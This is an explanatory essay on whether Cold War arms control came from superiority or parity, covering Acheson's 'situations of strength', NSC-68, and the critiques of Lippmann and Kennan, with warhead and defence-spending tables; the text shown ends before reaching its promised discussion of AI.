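# Negotiation from strength in the Cold War: whether superiority or parity produced arms control, and what follows for AI

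## Strength, parity and the arms treaties of the Cold War

Negotiation from strength is the policy of building up power and alliance unity before seeking agreement with a rival, so that the agreement reflects a favourable position. In 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, argued that agreements with Moscow would last only if the West first built "situations of strength", meaning places and issues where its position was so firm that the Soviet Union could gain nothing by pressing it. Officials and historians have argued ever since over whether strength had to come first. The same question has now come up in the debate over American and Chinese talks on artificial intelligence.

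The dates of the nuclear treaties don't consistently favor either superiority or parity as the explanation for arms control. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and it kept a large lead well into the 1960s. Yet the 1950s produced no treaty limiting either side's arsenal, which suggests that a lead alone was not enough to bring a rival to terms. The first nuclear arms treaty came in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead, and covered only testing. The first limits on long-range weapons came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly drawn level in missile launchers. This supports the case for parity, but in 1987, when the two governments agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, the Soviet Union had the larger stock of warheads.

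### The two blocs and what they negotiated about

The United States led the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which it founded in 1949 with Canada and ten European states. The Soviet Union dominated the communist governments of Eastern Europe and in 1955 bound them into an alliance, the Warsaw Pact. The border between the blocs ran through Germany. Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, and American, British and French troops stayed in its western half. From 1947 American policy was containment, which meant blocking Soviet expansion until Soviet conduct changed. The policy did not settle whether or when to negotiate before then.

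*An Introduction to Arms Control* (Larsen 2002) defines arms control broadly, as any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential. During the Cold War, most people used the term more narrowly, to mean agreed limits between rivals on weapons, their testing or their use. Arms control differs from disarmament, whose supporters regard weapons as a main cause of war and want fewer of them, or none. Arms controllers want a safer relationship between armed states, and may even accept more weapons of a certain type if those make a surprise attack less tempting. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, American strategists whose work around 1960 shaped the field, gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to make preparing for it cheaper, and to limit the damage if it came.

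Larsen writes that diplomats had generally assumed political tension must ease before serious arms agreements could follow. Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues thought instead that the shared fear of nuclear war was strong enough to support agreements between governments that remained enemies. Delay does little harm if no agreement is possible until the rival's politics change, but if a shared fear is enough, an agreement may be possible much earlier, and a government that delays can miss it.

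The historian John Maurer, quoted in Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), observes that arms control "is not always a cooperative enterprise". A government can use a treaty to limit its rival's strengths while keeping its own, a practice called competitive arms control.

### Warheads, launchers and the second strike

A warhead is the explosive device that a missile or an aircraft carries to a target. The "strategic" carriers, those with intercontinental reach, are land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and long-range bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union also built thousands of warheads for shorter ranges. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists American nuclear artillery shells, land mines, depth charges and a weapon that soldiers could fire from a jeep.

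A single missile may hold several warheads, each aimed at its own target, so counting carriers can give a very different balance from counting warheads. The American Minuteman III carried up to three, while the American MX and some versions of the Soviet SS-18 carried up to ten (Norris and Cochran, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, 1997). In 1972 the two governments froze their missile launchers at what Cameron calls approximate parity. Yet the Pentagon's count for the middle of that year gave the United States 5,700 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 2,500 (reproduced in Norris, Arkin and Cochran, *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*). The agreement did not limit warheads (The Moscow Times, *Russia Overtakes US in Nuclear Warhead Deployment*), and both sides went on to load more of them onto each missile. By Norris and Cochran's count,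 the Soviet strategic total rose from 2,550 warheads at the end of 1972 to 10,620 at the end of 1987.

Parity here means rough equality, in which neither side expects to gain a usable lead, even if they have different numbers of weapons. Superiority means a clear lead in the weapons under negotiation, whether or not the side that is ahead can use it to coerce anyone.

Whether a nuclear lead is usable depends largely on the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Suppose one country has six times as many warheads as its rival and strikes first, at missile sites, airfields and ports. If the attack misses even a few dozen of the rival's weapons, the rival can still destroy the attacker's largest cities. A bigger stockpile does not guarantee that the attacker can destroy nearly all of those weapons. The rival's protection comes from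 having some weapons that the attacker cannot find or cannot hit in time.

Norris and Cochran report that the United States kept about 60 per cent of its missile submarines at sea, where they were hard to find, and about 30 per cent of its bombers ready to take off within some 15 minutes. The Soviet Union kept only 15 to 20 per cent of its submarines at sea and no bombers on alert. It relied mainly on land-based missiles and kept more than 80 per cent of them ready to fire within minutes. A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, which is why the 1972 agreements covered defensive as well as offensive systems. On the value of a numerical lead, Cameron writes that by the time of the 1963 test ban President John F. Kennedy had realised that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation.

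### Why inspection was a sensitive matter

Each party to an arms agreement wants to check that the other is keeping it. Verification includes every means of checking, from satellites to inspectors on the ground. But intrusive checks expose secret information and military sites to a foreign power.

The Soviet Union had much more to lose from mutual inspection than the United States did. American governments published budgets and defended weapons programmes before Congress, while Soviet governments, as Norris and Cochran note, traditionally released virtually nothing about their own forces. Inspections would therefore have taught Washington much more than they taught Moscow. They could also have made a small force more vulnerable, because an inspector who counts the bombers at an airfield also learns where the airfield is, and secrecy about location helps a small force survive an attack. The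 weaker side thus had a reason to refuse inspectors even if it intended to keep its word.

Larsen attributes the failure of the early American proposals mainly to Soviet objections to verification. These proposals included the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Open Skies proposal of 1955, which would have let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. Eric Edelman makes a similar point in *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), a brief for the Washington think tank CSBA. He argues that the contrast between a closed Soviet society and an open American one obstructed nuclear agreements from the start, and that the two sides worked around it with "national technical means", chiefly satellites and aircraft, which let each watch the other without sending in inspectors.

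By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in missile launchers, and the Americans could count those launchers from space. The timing of the first strategic limits therefore fits equally well whether the missing condition had been parity or verification.

### The treaties and the warhead totals

The main Cold War arms agreements began with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the two SALT I agreements of 1972, an Interim Agreement on missile launchers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defences. A second round ended in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the US Senate never ratified. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American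 and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991. New START, the last treaty to restrict American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the reference page *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia*.

The table below shows warhead totals alongside the treaties from four years. The American figures are official. The 1950 figure comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the others come from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen for the Nuclear Notebook, a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as reprinted in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

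| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) | Agreement signed that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | None |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,478 | SALT I (Interim Agreement and ABM Treaty) |
| 1987 | 23,575 | 43,000 | INF Treaty |

The figures in the Soviet column are uncertain. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) explains that such estimates rest on public information, historical records and occasional leaks. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the Soviet peak of 1986 at about 40,700 warheads, while Norris and Kristensen put it at 45,000, the number that Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, gave in 1993. On either estimate, the Soviet total in the late 1980s was far above the American one.

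Warhead totals also don't measure explosive power. In 1960 the American stockpile held 18,638 warheads with a combined yield of about 20,500 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). By 1972 it held some 8,000 more warheads, but their combined yield had fallen to about 8,500 megatons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The Soviet stockpile's total yield stayed considerably higher than the American stockpile's in the later Cold War, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997).

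The table's warhead totals also don't match what the treaties covered. The agreements dealt with tests, launchers, defences and missiles, and none capped the number of warheads in a stockpile. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, note that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads. The totals therefore show roughly who was ahead when the two governments signed, but not what the governments gave up.

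### Three things that "strength" can mean

People who recommend negotiating from strength often have different things in mind, and the Cold War record looks different depending on which.

The plainest measure of strength is superiority in weapons. By that measure, the American position was strongest in the 1950s and early 1960s, but Norris doubts that superiority was worth much even then. He argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, so the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it. He relies on the course of the arms race, which is good evidence on whether the lead lasted but weaker evidence on whether Soviet leaders, while they were behind, made concessions they would otherwise have refused.

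Strength can also mean cohesion, the ability of allies to agree on a policy and carry it out under pressure. Cohesion need not rise and fall with the number of warheads. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, yet Cameron describes growing restiveness in the alliance in those years. France had set its own course, and Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, was pursuing closer contacts with the East. The Soviet Union had trouble with its own allies and sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. But cohesion and weapons do affect each other. Cameron argues that American governments went on improving their nuclear forces under the treaties partly to reassure nervous allies. A weapon can reassure allies even if it gives no usable advantage over the enemy.

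The trend in strength also matters. A government that expects to be stronger in five years has a reason to wait, and one whose lead is shrinking has a reason to settle now. The rival will usually want the opposite. Even in hindsight, the direction of the trend can depend on the measure. Between 1962 and 1963 the American lead grew by about 1,700 warheads, while the ratio between the two stockpiles fell from 7.7 to 1 to 6.6 to 1. The trend was clearer by 1972, when the American total had dropped by more than 4,700 from its peak and the Soviet Union was adding about 1,400 warheads a year. The Soviet total passed the American one in 1978. Stockpiles are only one measure of the trend, since a government may have more warheads every year while its economy becomes less able to pay for them.

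### The competing answers

Acheson and his successors have argued that a rival will accept and keep a tolerable agreement only once the other side is strong enough to make the rival's pressure pointless. The columnist Walter Lippmann and the diplomat George Kennan, who had framed the policy of containment, objected that a government waiting until it is strong enough can put off negotiation indefinitely and miss possible settlements. Others maintain that binding limits require parity, because a country that is ahead will not give up its lead, and its rival will not agree to limits that prevent it from catching up.

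Perhaps relative power was never the deciding factor, and agreements came when leaders shared a danger, could check compliance or had political reasons at home to agree. Cameron, for example, argues that in the treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972 the two superpowers were jointly containing threats to an order that suited them both, above all a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and unrest within their own blocs.

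## The case for building strength first: Acheson and NSC-68

Dean Acheson made the case for strength first over a few weeks in early 1950, when events seemed to be going against the United States. The Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949, and Mao Zedong's Communists had won the Chinese civil war. On 31 January, President Harry Truman authorised work toward a hydrogen bomb. When a reporter asked him on 9 February whether the new weapon called for a national debate, he recommended the statement Acheson had made the day before, according to a transcript at the Truman Library (1950).

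### Agreements that register facts

Acheson had told his news conference that agreements with the Soviet government were useful only when they "register facts or a situation which exists", as Time magazine quoted him. No court or police force can make a great power keep a treaty. It keeps one when it would gain nothing by breaking it, and that depends on the actual situation rather than the text. Acheson's predecessor, George Marshall, had returned from a failed conference in London in 1947 with a similar view. He said that agreements between states generally reflect a settlement and do not cause one, according to a later article in Time.

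Acheson concluded from this that the West should strengthen weak countries. War had left weak places all over the world, and he called each of them an invitation to Moscow "to fish in troubled waters", as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (1950). Soviet leaders had no reason to sign an agreement that would stop them from pressing on a weak country while they could hope to gain by it. If Western aid made the country strong enough to resist, they lost that hope, and a lasting agreement became possible. Strength therefore widened the range of questions on which the two sides could agree. In *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR*, R. Love (1950), a State Department official, picked out two of Acheson's own examples of such aid, the arms programme for allies and the European Recovery Program (the Marshall Plan).

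On 16 February Acheson spoke at the White House to the Advertising Council, a private group that helped with government campaigns. The State Department published a summary as Acheson's *Task of today's diplomacy* (1950). He ruled out a preventive war, which he thought impossible for a democracy, and said the only way to deal with the Soviet Union was to create "situations of strength", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Cold War* (1950). He said the United States would discuss any outstanding issue but would not propose new talks, because doing so would raise public hopes that only huge concessions could satisfy.

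Acheson cited Berlin as proof. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to the western half of the city, and the United States and Britain supplied it by air until Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949. In his view, Soviet leaders gave way once they no longer gained from obstruction. He read events in Greece and Turkey the same way, arguing that understandings came only after Soviet efforts to control the two countries had failed.

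Berlin supports part of the doctrine well. The United States held an atomic monopoly throughout the blockade, but this did not prevent it. The West's ability to keep the city fed, along with its embargo on trade with the Soviet zone of Germany, seems to have changed the Soviet calculation. That is strength in Acheson's sense, and it does not depend on superiority in weapons. But the 1949 settlement only restored the West's earlier access to the city. In Greece and Turkey, too, the West held on to positions that Moscow was trying to take. None of the three cases shows that strength could persuade Soviet leaders to give up territory they already controlled, which the terms Acheson announced next required them to do.

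### The seven points at Berkeley

On 16 March, in an address that Teaching American History reprints as *Speech at Berkeley, California* (1950), Acheson listed what Soviet leaders could do to make coexistence more tolerable:

1. Agree to peace treaties for Germany, Austria and Japan, accept free elections to unify Germany, and let a United Nations commission into North Korea.
2. Withdraw Soviet soldiers and police from the satellite states of Eastern Europe and stop using force to keep unpopular governments in power there.
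3. End their obstruction and boycotts at the United Nations.
4. Join in effective control of atomic weapons and in limiting armaments generally.
5. Stop using foreign Communist parties to overthrow governments.
6. Treat foreign diplomats with decency.
7. Stop giving their own people a distorted picture of the outside world.

Acheson presented the points as practical matters. He said that the United States was not trying to change the Soviet Union's government or social structure, and that it would accept any kind of regime in Eastern Europe that was independent. Moscow could have met some of the points easily, since a government can send its delegates back to the United Nations, or leave diplomats alone, by giving an order. Others threatened the basis of Soviet power. Free elections would probably have removed most of the governments of Eastern Europe, and Acheson admitted that Soviet leaders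 would find it hard, under their system, to let an international atomic authority work on their territory. All seven points concerned Soviet conduct, while Acheson promised a general American willingness to reach binding settlements in good faith. He denied that this was a one-sided bargain.

Five days later, in a private conversation, Christian Herter, a Republican congressman, suggested putting the seven points to Moscow in a new attempt at agreement. Acheson wanted to build up the United States and its friends first, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950). After that, he thought, Soviet leaders might be willing to retreat and agree on the points. Even then the West must keep its strength, because Moscow would back out wherever it thought it could get away with it. He saw a military gain in peace treaties for Germany and Austria, which could move the Soviet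 army back from near the Rhine to Poland, or to Russia itself.

So Acheson hoped to obtain these terms eventually and did not mean them as an opening bid. Together they came close to a demand that the Soviet Union become a different kind of power. It is also hard to see what Moscow stood to gain by accepting, since it would give up its forward positions while the Western strength that had brought it to do so remained in place.

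### What negotiation was for

The fullest statement of the doctrine was a secret National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*. It came out of a review of American objectives that Truman had also ordered on 31 January. Paul Nitze, who had just replaced George Kennan as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the review, and his group finished in early April. *NSC 68* compared four courses: continuing current policy, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, or rapidly building up the political, economic and military strength of the non-Communist world. It recommended the build-up. Kennan thought that early drafts exaggerated Soviet ambitions for expansion.

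Before weighing the four courses, NSC-68 explained the role of negotiation in all of them. Its general rule was that a negotiator tries for an agreement somewhat better than his real position justifies, and does not settle for one worse than that position requires. A government whose power is slipping will therefore get poor terms. The paper also credited the Soviet Union with four advantages in any negotiation. It could keep its own condition secret, so that it knew more about the West than the West knew about it. It could ignore public opinion at home, and it did not have to agree its terms with any ally. It could also try to sway opinion in other countries while shielding its own people from foreign influence.

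In a 1993 lecture, which appears in Nitze and Drew's *NSC-68* (1994), Nitze said the drafters had debated whether to seek talks immediately or wait until the build-up was well under way. The drafters concluded that early talks would be "fruitless" because Soviet leaders saw the United States as relatively weak.

Even fruitless talks could be useful, however, and NSC-68 gave negotiation three uses. The first was to win public support. Voters would not back firm policies and costly programmes unless their governments looked ready to make peace, so the West had to offer terms that ordinary people would think fair. NSC-68 expected Moscow to reject such terms or accept them and cheat. Either response would show the public that Soviet leaders could not meet the terms without changing their system. For some time after the build-up began, NSC-68 said, an offer of a general settlement along the lines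 of the Berkeley speech could be "only a tactic", though one that might also reduce the immediate risk of war.

The second use was to settle particular disputes as Soviet leaders adjusted to a stronger West. Each agreement would put a Soviet retreat on record and make the next one easier. The third was to clear the way for the build-up. Washington wanted to make arrangements with West Germany, Japan and Austria that excluded the Soviet Union. That would be difficult unless Western negotiators had first tried for general peace treaties and Moscow had shown it would not accept them.

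NSC-68 thus described negotiation as "not a possible separate course of action" but a means of gaining support for the build-up, recording its progress and helping it along. The paper did seek a reliable settlement eventually, but held that a settlement could only record a contest the West had already won.

The same officials wanted real talks on specific disputes as these became negotiable, so the remark about tactics does not prove bad faith on every issue. But they were prepared to make general offers they expected to fail. Moscow's rejection of a Western offer in these years is therefore weak evidence that it would have rejected a more serious one.

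### Which agreements could safely come first

NSC-68 also set out the order in which agreements could come. The United States' clear lead was in atomic weapons, so abolishing them would disarm it more than the Soviet Union and leave Western Europe facing the Soviet army. Moscow might agree to abolition in order to attack with conventional forces, and the United States would then have to fight while racing to rebuild its most important weapon. For the time being, the West would have to insist that any atomic agreement come with conventional limits, and perhaps also with peace treaties and a Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe. Once Western conventional forces could hold off a Soviet attack, the United States could take up the issues in any order.

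By this reasoning, the West would be strong enough when its armies could stop a Soviet offensive without atomic weapons. In public, Acheson set a much higher bar. By Love's account of the February speeches, working agreements would follow when the West had eliminated all its areas of weakness, which no alliance is ever likely to do. NSC-68 also left room to refuse an arms agreement. If Moscow unexpectedly accepted effective control of both atomic and conventional arms but changed none of its other policies, the United States would have to consider "very carefully" whether it could agree.

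NSC-68 acknowledged that waiting was risky. Under any system of atomic control, inspectors would have to account for all the uranium and plutonium that each country had produced for bombs. As the Soviet stock grew, so would the amount that Moscow could hide. An early agreement would therefore be safer than a late one, but NSC-68 saw no chance of getting one. Effective control meant opening the Soviet Union to inspectors and handing its atomic plants to an international authority, and the paper judged that Soviet leaders would not accept this until relative power had shifted a long way against them.

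### An atomic lead that Washington would not use

NSC-68 stated that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force Moscow into acceptable agreements. The drafters wrote that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and they doubted that it would work. Even if American bombers destroyed every target, the Soviet Union might not ask for terms, and its army might still occupy Western Europe. They expected that by 1954 the Soviet Union would be able to do serious damage to the United States in return. Nitze later summarised their conclusion that, in the long run, the net benefit from nuclear forces would decline toward zero.

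For the moment, however, the lead deterred a deliberate Soviet attack and gave the West time to build other kinds of strength. NSC-68 called for sound economies, allies confident enough not to drift into neutrality, and conventional forces that could meet a local attack without starting an atomic war. It did not ask the West to match the Soviet Union item for item.

Superiority remained part of the plan. NSC-68 called for more atomic weapons and argued that an American hydrogen bomb would, for a time, allow increased pressure on Moscow. But it gives little support to the view that a lead in the weapons under negotiation brings a rival to terms, because the United States already had such a lead and NSC-68 judged it insufficient.

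NSC-68 expected waiting to improve the West's position because the American economy was much larger than the Soviet one. It put American output in 1949 at $255 billion and Soviet resources at about $65 billion. Moscow already devoted 14 per cent of its resources to military spending, and the United States only 6 per cent. NSC-68 argued that the military balance was moving against the West because Western governments were spending little, and that they could reverse the trend by spending more.

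NSC-68 was too pessimistic about the military balance. American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with some 175 divisions fit for combat. In his 1993 lecture, Nitze said that only a third of these had turned out to be at full strength, while another third were at half strength and the rest were skeleton units. If the West was stronger in 1950 than NSC-68 assumed, the paper's case for putting off talks was weaker.

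### Korea and the rearmament of the West

Truman sent NSC-68 back without adopting it and asked for cost estimates, which Nitze's group had left out. The defence secretary, Louis Johnson, had promised to hold the military budget to about $13 billion, and Nitze expected to need about $40 billion a year. In 1993 Nitze attributed the omission to Acheson, who wanted the government to settle its policy before it discussed the cost. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze had been blunter in 1953, when he told a seminar that the drafters would never have won the agreement they needed from other officials if the paper had included a figure.

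The North Korean invasion of South Korea in June 1950 ended the argument over money. Truman asked Congress for an extra $10 billion for American forces and $4 billion in military aid, most of it for NATO countries. On 30 September he approved the conclusions of NSC-68. In December, after Chinese troops had pushed American forces back in Korea, he declared a national emergency and asked for another $16.8 billion.

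The official figures below come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. Fiscal years then ended on 30 June, so the 1950 figure almost entirely predates the war.

| Fiscal year | US defence spending ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 13.7 | 5.0% |
| 1951 | 23.6 | 7.4% |
| 1952 | 46.1 | 13.2% |
| 1953 | 52.8 | 14.2% |
| 1954 | 49.3 | 13.1% |
| 1956 | 42.5 | 10.0% |

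American defence spending nearly quadrupled in three years. Some of the money paid for the fighting in Korea, so the peak overstates the lasting build-up. But in fiscal 1956, well after the armistice of July 1953, the United States still spent twice as large a share of its output on defence as in 1950. The sum was roughly what Nitze had estimated. By his account, most of the increase went to conventional forces, as the strategy required.

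The European allies also rearmed. A State Department briefing from early 1951, which the Truman Library holds with Love's summary, put the military budgets of NATO countries, evidently excluding the United States, at $7.9 billion for the current year, up from $5.3 billion before the Korean War. The United States sent more troops to Europe, and General Dwight Eisenhower began organising NATO's forces under a single command. Nitze recalled that until then the North Atlantic Treaty had been mainly a political promise, without an organisation that could fight.

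The most contentious step was to arm West Germany, only a few years after the defeat of Hitler. The State Department officials who prepared the briefing thought the defence of Europe was manageable with German manpower and industry, but that if West Germany became neutral, defending the rest of the continent west of the Rhine would be almost impossible. They wanted safeguards against a separate German national army, and they noted that West German leaders were using their bargaining position to seek fuller sovereignty. Moscow said it would not permit West Germany to rearm, but West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

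In Germany's case, building strength conflicted with negotiating. NSC-68 had listed what Moscow would most want from talks: an end to the American atomic arsenal, a halt to the mobilisation of the West's greater resources, and an American withdrawal from Europe and Japan. German rearmament was part of that mobilisation, so Soviet leaders might have made large concessions to prevent it. Once West Germany was in the alliance, Washington could no longer offer to keep it out. When Stalin proposed a united, neutral Germany in March 1952, Western governments had to weigh his offer against the defence they were building.

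The emphasis on force also affected how American policy sounded abroad. In September 1951 Truman said that present circumstances required the United States to rely on force rather than diplomacy in dealing with Russia. Critics warned that Moscow might conclude that negotiating was pointless and move closer to war. According to *U.S. Desire for Peace* (1951), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, Acheson replied that the aim was still peace, but that the free world needed the strength to enforce it.

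In 1953, the year they left the State Department, Acheson and Nitze judged the results differently. Acheson argued in *The High Price of World Leadership* that Western strength had forced the Soviet Communist Party to adopt a new policy at its congress in the autumn of 1952. But the policy he described was an attempt to split the Western coalition and end the American military role in Europe, which fell well short of accepting Western terms. Nitze thought the West had not built enough. In one of his last papers for the Truman administration, he complained that the defence programme had never matched its stated objectives. He wrote that Pentagon officials had repeatedly told him they had never designed it to produce a "situation of strength".

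## The case for negotiating sooner: Lippmann and Kennan

If Western rearmament never produced a situation of strength, as Nitze complained in 1953, then by Acheson's rule the time for a general settlement had not arrived. Two critics objected to such delay, for different reasons. Walter Lippmann, then perhaps the most prominent American columnist, argued from 1947 that Washington was neglecting the one negotiation that mattered. George Kennan, whose article Lippmann was attacking, wanted Western Europe to recover before negotiating. He decided in 1948 that it had recovered enough, and by 1957 he was calling for a withdrawal of armies much like the one Lippmann had proposed.

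### Lippmann's objection to containment

Kennan published "The Sources of Soviet Conduct" in July 1947 under the pseudonym "X", and Foreign Affairs' anthology *A New Cold War?* (2018) reprints it. He argued that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify dictatorship at home, so they could never sincerely believe they shared aims with capitalist countries. The West should treat any document they signed that suggested otherwise as a tactical manoeuvre. The United States would have to block Soviet expansion patiently, with "counter-force at a series of constantly shifting geographical and political points", until Soviet power broke up or mellowed.

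That September and October, Lippmann replied in a series of columns for the New York Herald Tribune, as the historian C. Ben Wright recounts in *Mr. "X" and Containment*. He called containment a "strategic monstrosity". The columns became a book, and *Excerpts from The Cold War* (1947) gives his reasons. He accepted confronting Soviet power with American power, but he thought containment would waste American power. Moscow would choose where and when to press, he argued, and Washington would have to respond through weak and unreliable client governments around the Soviet border. The effort would draw resources away from Western Europe, whose people knew that their cities would be the battlefield if a clash got out of hand. The United States would be doing all this only in the hope that the Soviet Union would change within ten or fifteen years.

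Lippmann thought hostile powers could still reach agreement. Rival powers had reached settlements before, though they had seldom trusted each other or shared a purpose, and he saw dealing with unfriendly governments as the purpose of diplomacy.

Lippmann wanted American diplomats to concentrate on getting the Soviet, American and British armies out of continental Europe. The Allies had agreed at Yalta in 1945 on a provisional line where their armies would meet, and he feared that it was becoming a permanent border between two coalitions. Washington had protested against Soviet control of Poland, Hungary and their neighbours, but he thought protests would achieve nothing while the Red Army stayed. Once it had gone home, any return would be an open invasion, which the United States would deter by threatening to attack the Soviet Union's vital centres by air and sea.

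Lippmann thus gave strength a different role from the one Acheson gave it three years later. The United States would build up its striking power until it had a treaty, with the stated purpose of adding weight to its demand for withdrawal, but it would make that demand without first strengthening every weak place. Lippmann's agenda was much shorter than Acheson's seven points at Berkeley. He wanted Moscow to withdraw its troops, and he regarded elections, ideology and forms of government as secondary.

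A single demand is easier to bargain over than seven, and whole armies are hard to hide. But Soviet troops also kept governments friendly to Moscow in power across Eastern Europe, so Lippmann was asking for something Soviet leaders valued highly. His reliance on American striking power also had limits. The Berlin blockade of 1948 does not refute him, because it was not an invasion, but a Germany without foreign armies could have faced a good deal of similar pressure short of invasion.

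### Kennan's lower threshold

Kennan did not advocate early talks at first. At the Moscow embassy in the winter of 1945–46, he drafted rules for dealing with the Russians, which Wright lists. One was to make no request unless Washington was ready to show its displeasure at a refusal. Another was to discourage high-level exchanges unless at least half of the initiative came from the Soviet side. Wright argues that Kennan trusted firmness because he assumed that the United States had military superiority, which would make Stalin hesitate to risk war.

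Kennan differed from Acheson and Nitze mainly over the nature of the threat. He believed it was political and ideological rather than military, so he gave priority to rebuilding Western Europe, western Germany and Japan, according to a paper from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). If the main danger was that exhausted countries would turn to Communism, the strength the West needed was economic recovery and confident governments, which it could achieve within a few years. By mid-1948 Kennan thought Western Europe had improved enough for talks with Moscow to begin, according to New World Encyclopedia's *George F. Kennan*. He agreed with Acheson that strength should come before negotiation, but he set the threshold much lower and thought the West had crossed it before Acheson became secretary of state.

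Washington made one small test of this belief. Kennan's staff had drafted Plan A, a proposal for a united Germany and a pull-back of the occupying armies. Acheson did not put it forward when the foreign ministers of the four occupying powers met in May 1949. But Nitze later recalled that Acheson let Charles Bohlen, a State Department expert on the Soviet Union, ask informally whether Moscow would consider something similar. Bohlen asked General Vasily Chuikov, the Soviet military governor in eastern Germany, who replied that the Germans hated the Russians and that Soviet forces had to stay. Miscamble (1996), in *Rejected Architect and Master Builder*, gives this account and quotes a letter of January 1957 in which Acheson said that his attempt to work out something on Germany that May had helped convince him that Soviet leaders would probe any soft spot they saw.

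Chuikov's answer counts against Kennan's belief that Moscow was ready to bargain over Germany. But it is weak evidence, since it was one general's reply to an informal question about a plan Washington had never offered.

### The memorandum of January 1950

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led Kennan's staff to review American policy on the international control of atomic energy. Kennan described the unfinished study to Acheson and other officials on 3 November, according to *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff, Department of State* (1949). He completed his memorandum on 20 January 1950, eleven days before Truman authorised work toward a hydrogen bomb.

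Kennan thought that the US government could not decide what to propose to Moscow until it knew what its nuclear weapons were for. It could keep them only to deter a nuclear attack and retaliate if one came, or it could plan to use them from the start of any major war with the Soviet Union. Kennan favoured the narrower purpose, partly because the United States could then give up its weapons if the Soviet Union did the same. If it built its whole defence around them, it could not give them up and would have to hope that Moscow refused any American offer to abolish them. Kennan opposed the hydrogen bomb because it would deepen American dependence on nuclear weapons, and he wanted another attempt at international control first.

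John Hickerson read a draft and disagreed with most of it. In his *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs* (1950), he complained that the draft treated the atomic bomb as morally different from other weapons and relied in part on Soviet good faith. Kennan's staff had proposed a temporary scheme that would suspend some atomic activities while the two sides looked for a permanent one. Hickerson thought its inspection rules were inadequate in places, yet still too intrusive for Moscow to accept. He also insisted that the United States should not give up its chief offensive weapon unless the Soviet Union made matching cuts in its offensive forces.

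That last objection was strong, because American planners relied on the bomb to counter the Soviet army. Kennan's approach required either a smaller Soviet army or larger Western ones, which would have been expensive. Although he opposed NSC-68, it also favored depending less on atomic weapons. But Kennan doubted that Moscow intended to attack at all.

The case against the hydrogen bomb did not persuade Acheson. Miscamble reports that after listening to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory and opposed the new weapon, Acheson asked an aide how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer remembered Acheson as depressed by the issue and unable to see how any president could survive a decision not to build the bomb. Acheson's question is a good objection to unilateral restraint, but a weaker one to Kennan's proposal to seek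 an agreement before going ahead with the bomb.

By then Kennan had little influence over the policy. On 17 February he wrote an eight-page review of American objectives and strategy for Acheson, who never received it, according to a paper in *ISSA Proceedings 1998* (1998). Jack Matlock, a later American ambassador in Moscow, said at a conference that Kennan eventually came close to disowning containment because he felt that American governments had relied too much on military force (Dresen, *Reflections on George F. Kennan*, 2008).

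### The Reith Lectures

Kennan thought West Germany's entry into NATO in 1955 made the problem worse. That October he wrote to Chester Bowles, a Democratic politician and diplomat, that Washington had made "a great mistake" in putting West Germany's military integration ahead of every other possibility. He thought this had damaged the only conceivable ways of reuniting the country. According to a participant whose account Miscamble cites, Kennan told a private meeting in New York early in 1957 that the West should hold out a tempting offer of a general European settlement.

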